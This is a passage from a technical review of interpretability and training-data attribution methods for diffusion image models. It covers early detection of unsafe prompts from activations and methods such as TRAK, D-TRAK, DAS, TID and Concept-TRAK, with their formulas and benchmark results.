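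ReSAE also did better than a TIDE-style dictionary on an older diffusion transformer that generates pictures from class labels. Using five features, ReSAE identified the time of a switch in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for the other dictionary and 33% by chance. The two did equally well after Yeung and colleagues removed information about the size of the change, which partly reveals the timing. They caution that ReSAE shows when a feature changed, but not what the feature means or whether it had any effect.

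### Reading safety signals early

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, tested how early a simple classifier can recognise an unsafe request from a model's activations. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Z-Image, all with 50 steps. Guidance already runs the network with and without the prompt, so they used the difference between the two sets of activations:

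$$D_t = H_t^{c} - H_t^{\varnothing}$$

A linear classifier received two numbers for each entry of the activation vectors at steps 5, 10 and 15: the average difference over all image positions and the typical size of that difference. Each generator had one classifier for nudity and another for violence. Each classifier was trained on 144 examples of the unwanted content and 256 harmless examples, with no adversarial prompts.

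With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless prompts, step 5 alone detected 88.4% of nudity prompts and 85.2% of violence prompts. Step 15 alone gave 92.2% overall, and all three steps together gave 94.5%. The choice of layer mattered more than the step. In SDXL, detection of nudity prompts rose from 73.6% at the earliest layer tested to 97.6% in the middle of the U-Net. In Z-Image, detection of violence prompts rose from 42.4% at the first layer to 95.5% at layer 14.

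Classifiers that used a single step raised more false alarms than the one that combined steps 5, 10 and 15. Li and colleagues chose the threshold using 200 harmless prompts separate from the test prompts, aiming for at most 7.5% false alarms. On the test prompts, the rates were 15.9% for step 5, 13.5% for step 10, 10.4% for step 15 and 4.2% for all three together. They also tested the combined classifier on harmless prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, after adapting it with 200 examples from the same benchmark. It wrongly flagged 5.3% of these prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

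These classifiers recognise unsafe prompts rather than predict unsafe pictures. The prompt is available before the first step, and $D_t$ isolates its effect. Li and colleagues also counted adversarial prompts as unsafe whether or not they worked. Accurate classification at step 5 therefore doesn't show that the picture is already certain to be unsafe. For the 40% of prompts whose outcome depended on the seed in Friedrich and colleagues' test, the classifier would also have to predict which seeds produce unsafe pictures.

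Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *Diffusion Probe*, but for image quality. They trained a small network to predict a finished picture's quality score from early attention maps. For 25-step runs, the table shows how well its predictions separated good pictures from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
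| SDXL | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| FLUX.1 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Some of this accuracy may come from recognising difficult prompts. But Cui and colleagues also used the predictions to choose the best of ten seeds for the same prompt, which raised the average score from the reward model ImageReward from 0.71 to 0.82 in SDXL and from 1.02 to 1.06 in FLUX.1. Early attention maps therefore contain some information about the individual picture. Repeating the experiment with a safety classifier would show whether they also predict which pictures will be unsafe.

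### Which tools carry over

Deleting a prompt word and comparing the finished pictures works the same way however many steps the model takes, because the test uses only the prompts and the finished pictures. The basic methods for training probes and SAEs also carry over from language models with little change.

Researchers who claim that a layer contains information about gender, or that a feature responds to nudity, should state the denoising steps at which they measured it. They should do the same for attention maps and steering strengths. Activation patching has to copy activations between matching steps, and the gradients used to estimate the influence of training images can also differ in size from step to step.

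Probes can work well at several steps even if the model represents a concept differently at each one. Zaleska and colleagues trained a new probe for every step, and Li and colleagues fitted a new classifier for each step they compared. A direct test would be to learn a direction for gender or nudity at one step, apply it at another, and repeat this for every pair of steps, with random directions as a control. Surkov and colleagues came closest with their transfer from one step to four, but they tested ordinary edits, such as changing an object or its colour, not harmful content.

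## Estimating which training images influenced an output

Prompt words and activations can explain how a trained model produced a picture, but not how it learned to draw such pictures. To study that learning, researchers estimate how the picture would have differed without particular training images. Leave-one-out retraining would measure this difference exactly, but it would take a million training runs for a set of a million images, so almost everyone relies on estimates.

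In *Training Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, Dai and Gifford (2023) use far fewer training runs. They train several models on overlapping parts of the data and average the models' noise predictions. Each training image goes to a different combination of models. With 20 models and ten per image, there are 184,756 combinations, more than enough for 50,000 images. To simulate a model that never saw a particular image, they drop the ten models trained on it and regenerate the output with the other ten.

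They checked this on handwritten digits, using seven models and removing whole classes of digits instead of single images. Dropping the models trained on the digit in the picture changed that digit 93% of the time. Dropping the models trained on a different digit still changed the pictured digit 43% of the time, perhaps partly because only four models remained. The approach also can't explain a model already trained in the ordinary way, such as Stable Diffusion.

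### From removing an image to a formula

Influence functions, which come from statistics, start from a single trained model. Instead of removing an image, they reduce its weight in the training loss by a tiny amount and extrapolate. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, set out the derivation for diffusion models. Let $\ell(\theta, x_j)$ be the loss on training image $x_j$, and let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss over all $N$ training images, which is lowest at the weights $\theta^*$. Reducing the weight of image $j$ by $\varepsilon$ gives new weights:

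$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \big[\,L(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell(\theta, x_j)\,\big]$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ nothing has changed, and at $\varepsilon = 1/N$ the image is gone. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) = \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(\theta(\varepsilon), x_j)$. Differentiating both sides at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = \nabla \ell(\theta^*, x_j), \qquad H = \nabla^2 L(\theta^*)$$

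Removing the image therefore moves the weights by about $\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x_j)$. If $m(\theta, x')$ is some measurement of the generated picture $x'$, it changes by about

$$\Delta m \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla m(\theta^*, x')^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(\theta^*, x_j)$$

The rightmost term in the formula is the training image's gradient, which is its pull on the weights. At the end of training, the pulls of all the images balance, so removing one upsets the balance. The matrix $H$, called the Hessian or the curvature, describes how sharply the average loss rises as the weights move away from $\theta^*$ in each direction. The inverse of $H$ converts the missing pull into a movement of the weights, which is small in directions where the loss rises sharply. The output gradient $\nabla m$ then converts that movement into a change in the measurement. If $m$ is the loss on the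 generated picture, a positive score means that removing the training image makes the model worse at reconstructing that picture.

As an example, take a model with only two weights. Suppose the curvature is 4 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the output gradient is (1, 1), and two training images have the gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). A plain dot product with the output gradient gives 2 for both images. Leaving out the factor $1/N$, their influences are

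$$(1,1)\cdot\left(\tfrac{2}{4},\,0\right) = 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1,1)\cdot\left(0,\,\tfrac{2}{1}\right) = 2$$

The second image has four times the influence because the other training images do less to fix the weight that it pulls on.

The derivation relies on assumptions that neural networks don't meet. Scarvelis and Solomon (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models*, note that the derivation requires a strictly convex loss, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. They also cite earlier work in which influence estimates for deep networks changed a lot with the network's settings. Because the formula is linear, the scores for several images add up, so it can't represent two interchangeable images, where removing either one changes nothing but removing both does.

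### Making the calculation affordable

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For a small image model with 35.7 million weights, it has about 1.3 quadrillion entries, which would take up about five petabytes.

TRAK, a method that researchers first developed for classifiers, shrinks the problem by random projection. It multiplies every gradient by a matrix of random numbers $P$, which reduces millions of entries to $k$ entries while roughly preserving dot products. Leaving out a weighting term, the score is

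$$\tau_j = \phi(x')^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_j), \qquad \phi(x) = P^\top\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x)$$

Each row of $\Phi$ is the projected gradient of one training image. The product $\Phi^\top\Phi$ measures how strongly those gradients vary in each direction and replaces the curvature. With $k = 32{,}768$, a common choice for diffusion models, the product has about a billion entries and fits on one graphics card.

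Mlodozeniec and colleagues keep the gradients at full size and simplify the curvature instead. They treat each layer separately, ignoring interactions between layers, and approximate its curvature as a Kronecker product $A \otimes B$, where $A$ describes the layer's inputs and $B$ the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its exact curvature matrix has a trillion entries, but $A$ and $B$ together have only two million. Inverting $A$ and $B$ separately also gives the inverse of their product.

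Both approaches add a small constant, the damping, to the diagonal of a matrix before inverting it. TRAK is sensitive to this constant and sometimes fails completely when it is too small. Finding a good value requires checking the scores against many retrained models, but the method is supposed to avoid that retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that their method worked reasonably well with any sufficiently small value.

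Unlearning turns the problem around. Instead of removing each training image to see what happens to the generated picture, it makes the model forget the generated picture and checks which training images the model gets worse at reconstructing. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, describe a version that takes one step in the weights and then scores each training image by the rise in its loss:

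$$\theta_- = \theta^* + \frac{\alpha}{N}F^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta^*, x'), \qquad \tau_j = \ell(\theta_-, x_j) - \ell(\theta^*, x_j)$$

Here $F$ is another approximation of the curvature and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. For a small step, the rise in loss is about $\frac{\alpha}{N}\nabla\ell(\theta^*,x_j)^\top F^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta^*,x')$, which is the influence formula with the two images swapped. In the example with two weights, the step is proportional to (0.25, 1), and the two training losses rise in proportion to 0.5 and 2, as before. Unlearning needs no gradients for the training images, but the model must process the whole training set again for every generated picture.

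### Checking the scores

The most common test of these methods is the linear datamodelling score (LDS). Researchers choose $K$ random subsets $D_1, \dots, D_K$ of the training data, often half of it each time, and train a new model on each. They then compare each subset's total attribution score with the measurement from the model trained on it:

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\left(\Big\{\sum_{x_j\in D_k}\tau_j\Big\}_{k=1}^{K},\;\; \big\{m(\theta_k, x')\big\}_{k=1}^{K}\right)$$

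In this formula, $\rho$ is the rank correlation, $\theta_k$ are the weights after training on $D_k$, and the scores are signed so that a higher total predicts a higher $m$. Training is partly random, so researchers often average $m$ over several models trained on each subset. A perfect method scores 100% and a useless one about 0%.

LDS measures only whether predictions are in the right order, so a method that overestimates every effect tenfold can still score 100%. It also tests totals over thousands of images, so a high score is weak evidence that the top-ranked image is ranked correctly. $m$ is usually the loss on the picture, but someone investigating a harmful output cares about the picture itself.

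The other test is to remove the top-ranked images, retrain the model and regenerate the picture from the same seed. If the picture changes much more than it does after removing the same number of random images, the top-ranked images influenced it, at least as a group. This test measures something closer to what an investigator wants to know, but it can take a full training run for each picture.

### What is different about diffusion models

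The natural measurement for a generated picture is the probability that the model would produce it. Diffusion models have no simple formula for this probability, so researchers use substitutes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider three: the ordinary training loss on the picture, a lower bound on the picture's log-probability, and the probability of the exact sequence of denoising steps that produced it. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) lists other methods based on sampling trajectories or on changes in the model's predicted distribution.

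The loss also depends on the randomly drawn noise and denoising step. Park and colleagues note that its gradients are noisy enough to need extensive averaging. In one test with TRAK, going from 10 denoising steps to 100 raised the LDS from 5.8% to 15.9% but took ten times as much computation.

Finally, gradients can be much longer at some steps than at others. Suppose a program compares two pictures at ten steps, and every gradient has length 10 at one step and length 1 at the rest. Dot products at the first of these are then 100 times as large for the same cosine similarity. A training image with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the generated picture at that step, and 0 at the others, gets a total of 10, while an image that matches perfectly but only at the other nine steps gets 9. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (Lin, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reduces this problem by rescaling the gradients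 before averaging over steps, which improved LDS for both methods tested.

Scarvelis and Solomon avoid gradients with respect to the weights altogether. They consider an ideal model, whose predictions depend only on the distribution of its training images. If a small share of new images joins the training set, the model's score $s_t(z)$, a rescaled version of its noise prediction for the noisy image $z$, changes at the rate

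$$g_t(z) = \frac{\nu_t(z)}{\rho_t(z)}\big(s_t^{\nu}(z) - s_t^{\rho}(z)\big)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the distribution of noisy versions of the original training images, $\nu_t$ is the same for the new images, and $s_t^\rho$ and $s_t^\nu$ are the scores of ideal models for each. The prediction shifts towards the new images, most strongly where $z$ could easily be a noisy version of one of them. Following this shift through every denoising step predicts how the finished picture would change. The predictions correlated with actual changes after retraining and fine-tuning, and the method doesn't need the model's original training data. But real networks aren't ideal models, and the formula leaves out anything that their architecture and training contribute.

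### The wrong loss works better

One would expect the best gradients for attribution to come from the loss that the model minimises during training. In 2023, Zheng, Pang and colleagues, in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, found that they don't. The researchers replaced the training loss in TRAK with the squared size of the predicted noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta\rVert^2 \;\longrightarrow\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta\rVert^2$$

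The new expression does not include the true noise $\epsilon$ and is not used in training. Zheng and colleagues call the choice theoretically unjustified. Yet their version, D-TRAK, raised the LDS on one small dataset from 15.9% to 25.7%, and D-TRAK with 10 denoising steps beat TRAK with 100. Among the mixtures of different expressions they tested, the one equivalent to the training loss did worst.

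Lin and colleagues offer an explanation. The training loss compares a model's prediction with the true noise, so it can miss a difference between two models. Suppose the true noise at some pixel is 1.0, the original model predicts 0.9, and the retrained model predicts 1.1. Both have a squared error of 0.01, so the loss hasn't changed, although the predictions differ by 0.2. Their Diffusion Attribution Score (DAS) instead estimates the difference between the two models' predictions:

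$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x'_t, t) - \epsilon_{\theta_{\setminus j}}(x'_t, t)\big\rVert^2$$

where $x'_t$ is the generated picture with added noise and $\theta_{\setminus j}$ are the weights after training without image $j$. On this account, D-TRAK did well because its expression leaves out the true noise.

In one test, researchers removed 1,000 random training images, retrained the model and regenerated 60 pictures. The change in a picture had a correlation of 0.26 with the change in loss and 0.49 with the change in predicted noise. The change in predicted noise was the better predictor, but it left most of the variation unexplained.

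DAS squares the difference, so it measures how much a training image influenced the output but not in which direction. This is a drawback for tracing harm. For a picture of a nude figure, a training image that made nudity less likely could score as highly as one that made it more likely.

The table gives each method's LDS for generated pictures, measured on the same benchmark with 100 denoising steps. CLIP similarity compares the pictures' CLIP vectors. CIFAR consists of photographs 32 pixels on each side, and ArtBench consists of paintings. The ArtBench model is Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned by training a small set of added weights.

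| Dataset | Training images | Trained weights | CLIP similarity | TRAK | D-TRAK | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | 5,000 | 35.7 million | 4.0% | 15.9% | 25.7% | 30.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 35.7 million | 1.7% | 10.3% | 16.1% | 23.7% |
| ArtBench-2 | 5,000 | 25.5 million | 8.7% | 20.0% | 26.5% | 32.3% |
| ArtBench-5 | 12,500 | 25.5 million | 6.6% | 19.5% | 23.9% | 32.8% |

DAS was the best method on every dataset, but a rank correlation of about 0.3 accounts for only a tenth of the variation in ranks. All the methods did worse on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-2, which has a tenth as many images. Lin and colleagues suspect that DAS did worse on CIFAR-10 partly because the benchmark was noisier, with one retrained model per subset instead of three. The ArtBench scores cover only the fine-tuning images, not the vast collection of web images Stable Diffusion had already learned from.

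D-TRAK also did better than TRAK when Zheng and colleagues retrained models without the 1,000 highest-ranked images, a fifth of the data in the CIFAR-2 test. In that test, the regenerated pictures' median CLIP similarity to the originals was lower without D-TRAK's choices (0.881) than without TRAK's (0.943). On ArtBench-2 the figures were 0.769 and 0.840.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues point out that Zheng and colleagues chose D-TRAK's change because it raised LDS, and that in TRAK the change also alters the approximation of the curvature. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues used a Kronecker approximation of the curvature, the ordinary training loss outperformed D-TRAK in every setting where they measured the loss. But when they tried to predict changes in the lower bound on the log-probability, the training loss worked better than the lower bound itself. They traced this partly to the denoising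 steps, since the loss at a noisier step often predicted changes at a cleaner step better than the cleaner step's own loss did.

Influence functions predict that removing some groups of training images will raise the loss on a generated picture and that removing others will lower it. In tests, removing images nearly always raised it. A negative score is therefore weak evidence that a training image raised the loss on the picture.

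*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) argues that much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from estimating different things rather than from inaccuracy. Influence has a definite value only once researchers specify the behaviour they are measuring and the change they have in mind. TRAK estimates a change in loss and DAS a change in predictions, so the two can rank the same training images differently without either being wrong.

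### More data makes single images matter less

Attribution to single images may stop being meaningful when the training set is large enough. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained models on random halves of a dataset and measured how likely each model was to generate a given picture. With enough training data, the likelihood was almost the same whichever half they used. They cite an earlier study in which models trained on completely separate sets of images generated nearly identical pictures from the same seed.

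That would make a low LDS on a large dataset hard to interpret, since there may be almost nothing left to predict. It also fits the earlier example of the male doctor, where no single training image made a difference. But a random half of a dataset still contains many images of male doctors, and many of nudity if the full set did. Removing every image of one kind could have a large effect even if no random removal does. Experiments that retrain models with different amounts of unsafe material test this directly.

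*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, September 2026) showed that removing well-chosen images still has an effect in training sets of 50,000 to 118,000 images. Its method, TID, builds on the idea behind DAS but compares the two models' scores instead of their noise predictions, so it also applies to flow matching. TID also uses Kronecker curvature, rescales the gradients, and adds the same noise to every image it compares.

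For each dataset, they trained a model with about 100 million weights, generated 20 pictures and ranked all the training images by estimated influence on each picture. They removed the top 2% for every picture, retrained the model and regenerated the pictures, then repeated everything with six seeds. The table shows how well the resulting changes in the pictures could be told apart from those after random removal, averaged over four similarity measures. A score of 0.5 means no better than random removal, and 1 means perfect separation.

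| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.613 | 0.590 | 0.704 |
| DINO similarity | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |

MUCS is an unlearning method from *Training data attribution in diffusion models via mirrored unlearning and noise-consistent skew* (2026). It did best on CIFAR-10, and TID did best on the other two datasets.

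MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs, is the only one of the three datasets on which the model learned to follow text. On this dataset, finding similar-looking images with DINO, which uses no information about the generator, did about as well as DAS and slightly better than D-TRAK. TID's lead over DINO was about 0.05, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.03. The more elaborate methods therefore had the smallest advantage in the setting most like a real text-to-image model.

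The test also has a weakness because Liu and colleagues removed the images for all 20 pictures together, which took away between a fifth and a third of the training set. Each picture could therefore have changed because of images removed for the other 19. High scores show that a method finds important images, but not necessarily that it matches them to the right picture.

To find out which parts of TID mattered, they changed one at a time on CIFAR-10.

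| Change to TID | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.835 |
| Use D-TRAK's expression | 0.814 |
| Use the training loss | 0.757 |
| Add different noise to each picture | 0.758 |
| Keep the original gradient sizes | 0.783 |
| Use the curvature that Mlodozeniec and colleagues recommend | 0.792 |

The first three changes support the earlier findings about the training loss and its dependence on random noise. The drop from 0.835 to 0.783 confirms that differences in gradient size can distort the ranking. The last row is more surprising because Mlodozeniec and colleagues had argued that their curvature was better justified in theory than the simpler kind TID uses. The best choice of curvature probably depends on the rest of the method. The smallest difference in the table could also be due to chance, since the unmodified version has a standard error of 0.027.

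### Attribution in milliseconds

The most accurate methods are far too slow for routine use. Wang and colleagues measured the time per query (one generated picture) for a model trained on about 100,000 MS-COCO images. For each method and each of 110 pictures, they also retrained the model without the 4,000 top-ranked images. Retraining separately for each picture avoids the problem of removing images for several pictures together. The last column gives the CLIP similarity between the original and regenerated pictures, so a lower number means the method found more influential images.

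| Method | Time per query | Storage | Similarity after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | – | 0.785 |
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 290 GB | 0.749 |
| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 30 GB | 0.644 |
| Unlearning | 2.3 hours | 1.9 GB | 0.580 |
| DINO similarity | 12 milliseconds | 0.35 GB | 0.627 |
| Distilled retrieval | 19 milliseconds | 0.35 GB | 0.605 |

Unlearning took almost 400 times as long to attribute a picture to training images as the model took to generate it, which was 21.5 seconds. TRAK needed 15 times as much storage as the training images themselves, and the images it selected hardly changed the pictures more than random ones did. Yet the loss rose twice as much with TRAK's selections (0.0071) as with random images (0.0035), another sign that the loss is a poor measure of how much a picture changes.

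Wang and colleagues propose distilled retrieval. They generated 5,000 pictures, found the 10,000 training images closest to each, and ranked these by unlearning. They then trained a small network to turn each image and its caption into a vector, so that highly ranked images have vectors close to that of the generated picture. A query then requires only a search for nearby vectors, which is more than 400,000 times as fast as unlearning. Most of the method's success comes from the ready-made DINO and CLIP vectors that the network starts with, since these alone gave a similarity of 0.629. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. D-TRAK's choices changed the pictures most when the change was measured by the difference in pixels.

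Liu and colleagues distilled TID in a similar way. Their fast version is called TIDE, but it is unrelated to the sparse autoencoder of the same name for diffusion transformers. It uses the diffusion model's own activations as input, so it needs no separate vision model. Preparing it took between 4 and 10 hours on one graphics card, depending on the dataset. It then attributed a picture in milliseconds, with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation TID needs per query. It scored 0.858, 0.850 and 0.748 on the three datasets, slightly outperforming TID on CIFAR-10. Developers would have to train a new version for every model and dataset.

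### From test datasets to the web

None of these retraining tests approaches the scale of a commercial image model. The largest used about 118,000 training images, while LAION-400M, a web collection that researchers use to study Stable Diffusion, has 400 million. If the time per image stayed the same, a single unlearning query over that collection would take more than a year, and TRAK's stored gradients would fill over a petabyte.

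Wang and colleagues applied distilled retrieval to Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each generated picture, they used CLIP to pick 100,000 candidates from LAION-400M and ranked only those by unlearning. Distilled retrieval learned to reproduce this ranking fairly well, and its performance was still improving when they ran out of training examples. But they lacked the resources to retrain Stable Diffusion without the top-ranked images, so the result shows only that distilled retrieval agrees with unlearning. Nobody has checked whether unlearning itself finds the right images at this scale.

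The ranking could also miss influential training images that look quite different from the generated picture, because CLIP selects only the most similar 0.025% of the collection as candidates. Captions mattered much more in the Stable Diffusion experiment than on MS-COCO. Networks that used only image vectors were considerably worse at reproducing the ranking, which suggests that unlearning tended to rank training images with similar captions higher. This might reflect how Stable Diffusion works, or it might be a quirk of unlearning in a large model.

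A ranking of training images can look plausible even when the method behind it is poor. For a generated picture of a skateboarder, every method that Liu and colleagues compared returned photographs of skateboarding, including the ones that did poorly when the team tested them by retraining the model. Similarly, if an investigator traces a generated picture of a stabbing and the method returns other stabbings, that shows only that the method can recognise stabbings.

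All the scores in these tests also apply to the whole picture. If the stabbing takes place in a kitchen, most of the top-ranked training images could be harmless pictures of kitchens, because cupboards and tiles cover more of the picture than the knife does. Park and colleagues designed Concept-TRAK to attribute a single concept in the picture instead.

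## Tracing a single concept or a bias to training data

Park and colleagues illustrate the limits of whole-image attribution with a generated pencil drawing of Pikachu. TRAK ranked other pencil drawings highly but missed images of Pikachu, the ones a copyright holder would care about. The pencil drawings may well have influenced the generated image, but only its style.

### How Concept-TRAK works

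Concept-TRAK keeps the influence formula, which uses the inverse curvature to link an output gradient to a training image's gradient, but it computes both gradients differently.

For the output gradient, the investigator writes a prompt $c$ that contains the concept and a prompt $c_-$ that leaves it out, such as "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and "pencil drawing". The network predicts the noise for both prompts from the same noisy latent $z_t$, and the difference is the concept direction:

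$$d_t = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_-)$$

Guidance uses the same kind of difference, with the empty prompt in place of $c_-$. The loss for the concept is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) + \lambda d_t\big] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\rVert^2$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling constant and $\mathrm{sg}$ (stop-gradient) treats the bracket as a fixed target. That target is the model's own prediction, shifted towards Pikachu, so the gradient describes how the weights would have to change to strengthen the concept.

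The training image's gradient comes from a similar loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \mathrm{sg}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c) + \lambda_t \nabla_{z_t}\lVert \hat z_0 - x_i\rVert^2\big] - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\big\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the training image's latent, $\hat z_0$ is the model's current estimate of the clean latent, and $\lambda_t$ is another scaling constant. This target shifts the prediction so that the estimate moves closer to the training image. A training image gets a high score if moving towards it and moving towards the concept require similar changes to the weights.

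Concept-TRAK makes two more changes so that the scores are less noisy. Adding random noise to a training image gives a different gradient each time, so Concept-TRAK instead runs the sampler backwards from the image (DDIM inversion), which always produces the same noisy latents. It also rescales the gradient at every denoising step to length 1 before averaging, so that no single step dominates.

The local version starts from the noise that produced a particular picture, while the global version draws fresh noise. For a picture of a bulldog-like dog, the local version returned pictures of bulldog-like dogs. Preparing the gradients for 100,000 images took 32 GPU hours, twice as long as it did for TRAK, and each query then took about three minutes.

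### Tests with known concepts

Park and colleagues trained a small model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it generate red triangles, which were not in its training data. They did the same with faces, leaving out every smiling man with glasses. The table gives the share of the ten top-ranked training images that contained the concept being traced, averaged over concepts.

| Generated pictures | Concept-TRAK | DAS | D-TRAK | TRAK |
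|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, familiar combination | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Shapes, new combination | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Faces, familiar combination | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Faces, new combination | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

For familiar combinations, finding similar pictures is enough, and DAS did slightly better than Concept-TRAK on faces. But for red triangles, DAS and D-TRAK returned only blue triangles, so they scored perfectly for shape and zero for colour. Random guessing would average about 0.33.

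The comparison favours Concept-TRAK because it ranks training images separately for each concept, while the older methods produce one ranking for the whole picture. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the older methods were not designed for this task. They also averaged those methods' gradients over 256 generated pictures that shared a concept but varied in other ways. DAS and D-TRAK then scored 1.00 on faces, the same as Concept-TRAK. An investigator who can generate hundreds of images of stabbings in different settings may therefore not need a specialised method.

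Averaging over pictures fails to isolate a concept when something else also stays constant across them. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, all 256 pictures for a prompt showed the same object in the same style, such as a cat drawn as graffiti. DAS and D-TRAK found the style with a precision of 0.925 but never found the object. Concept-TRAK scored 0.95 for style and 1.00 for objects.

#### Attribution by customization

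Real training sets have no record of which images taught the model a concept. The 2023 attribution-by-customization benchmark (AbC) creates one. Researchers teach a pretrained model a new concept from a few example images, generate pictures of it, and check whether an attribution method can find the examples among 100,000 images from LAION.

The original benchmark fine-tunes the model on the examples. Park and colleagues instead kept the model's weights fixed and learned only the vector for a new token. They used 20 concepts, with 20 pictures of each. They then added the parts of Concept-TRAK to TRAK one at a time, using 48 samples. Recall is the share of the examples that appeared in the top ten.

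| Method | Recall | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.04 | – |
| Add the concept loss | 0.261 | 0.221 |
| Add the new training loss | 0.335 | 0.074 |
| Add DDIM inversion | 0.564 | 0.229 |
| Add gradient normalisation | 0.955 | 0.391 |

Normalisation brought the largest gain, about 43% of the total. However, each gain depends on the order in which the components were added, and the experiment didn't test TRAK with normalisation alone. Rescaling gradients also improved whole-image attribution, so part of Concept-TRAK's advantage is probably unrelated to concepts.

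Because the weights were kept fixed, the examples affected the pictures only through the new token's vector, whereas ordinary training images influence a model's output through its weights. High recall in this version shows that Concept-TRAK can recognise the right images despite distracting styles and objects, but it's weaker evidence that the method can trace what a model learned in training.

### The unsafe-content case

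Park and colleagues also applied the global version to nudity and violence in Stable Diffusion 1.4, ranking a subset of 100,000 LAION images. For nudity, they compared the prompt "person, nude, naked" with "person". For violence, they compared the empty prompt with a list that included "zombie", "bloody", "gore", "skull" and "creature".

They present the top-ranked images as a gallery of training examples that contributed to sensitive concepts. The case study is qualitative, with no count of unsafe images, no comparison with another method and no retraining. The subset is also a tiny part of Stable Diffusion's training data, so it may not have included the most influential images.

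The choice of prompts also affects the ranking. The violence direction includes whatever the model associates with zombies and skulls, so a harmless Halloween costume could rank higher than a photograph of a street fight.

Rare concepts could be even harder to trace. A separate test on the same subset used a vision-language model to check whether the local version's top ten images showed the right animal. Precision was 0.93 for cats and 0.66 for tigers, but only 0.19 for jaguars, where the method sometimes returned tigers instead. The subset may contain fewer than ten jaguars, or the image model may have learned to draw jaguars partly from similar animals.

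Many I2P prompts lead to nudity without mentioning it, so $c_-$ can't be made by deleting a word. For concepts that the prompt doesn't name, Park and colleagues describe a variant that takes its direction from an image classifier. This would suit both unstated nudity and the gender of a doctor, but they report no tests of it.

### Containing a concept and causing it

All these precision scores measure whether the top-ranked images contain the concept. Low precision clearly indicates failure, but high precision doesn't show that the model would draw less nudity if it had been trained without those images.

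The linear datamodelling score (LDS) does involve retraining, but Park and colleagues give two reasons for not using it. First, it takes too much compute. Training a barely adequate text-to-image model on MS-COCO takes about 8 GPU-days, and LDS often needs at least 64 models, or more than 500 GPU-days. Second, a random half of the data still contains plenty of examples of a common concept, so training on only that half hardly changes the model's output.

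Both points are fair, but if a model still draws nudity after losing half of its nude training images, removing the ten top-ranked images will achieve nothing, however precise the ranking is. A better test would remove more and more of the top-ranked images, retrain each time, and compare the results with removing images chosen by an ordinary nudity detector. None of the Concept-TRAK experiments did this.

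### Comparing responses along the denoising trajectory

In October 2026, *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* introduced CADT, a method that compares how the model's activations respond to a concept at successive denoising steps. It adds noise to an image and runs the network twice on the same noisy latent, once with the target condition $c$ and once with a reference condition $c_{\text{ref}}$, such as "red triangle" and "blue triangle". The response at layer $\ell$ is

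$$R_{\ell,t}(x) = H_\ell(z_t,t,c) - H_\ell(z_t,t,c_{\text{ref}})$$

where $H_\ell$ is the layer's activations. CADT records how strong this response is and in which direction it changes between steps. It does this for the generated picture and every training image, then scores each training image by how well its record matches the picture's, giving less weight to patterns common across the training set.

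For unseen red triangles, precision in the top ten was 92% for shape and 94% for colour. D-TRAK found the right colour almost every time but the right shape only 1% of the time. This reverses its result in the Concept-TRAK experiment, so a whole-image method can pick up different parts of a picture depending on the details of the setup. The comparison tables cover whole-image methods, so they don't show whether CADT improves on Concept-TRAK.

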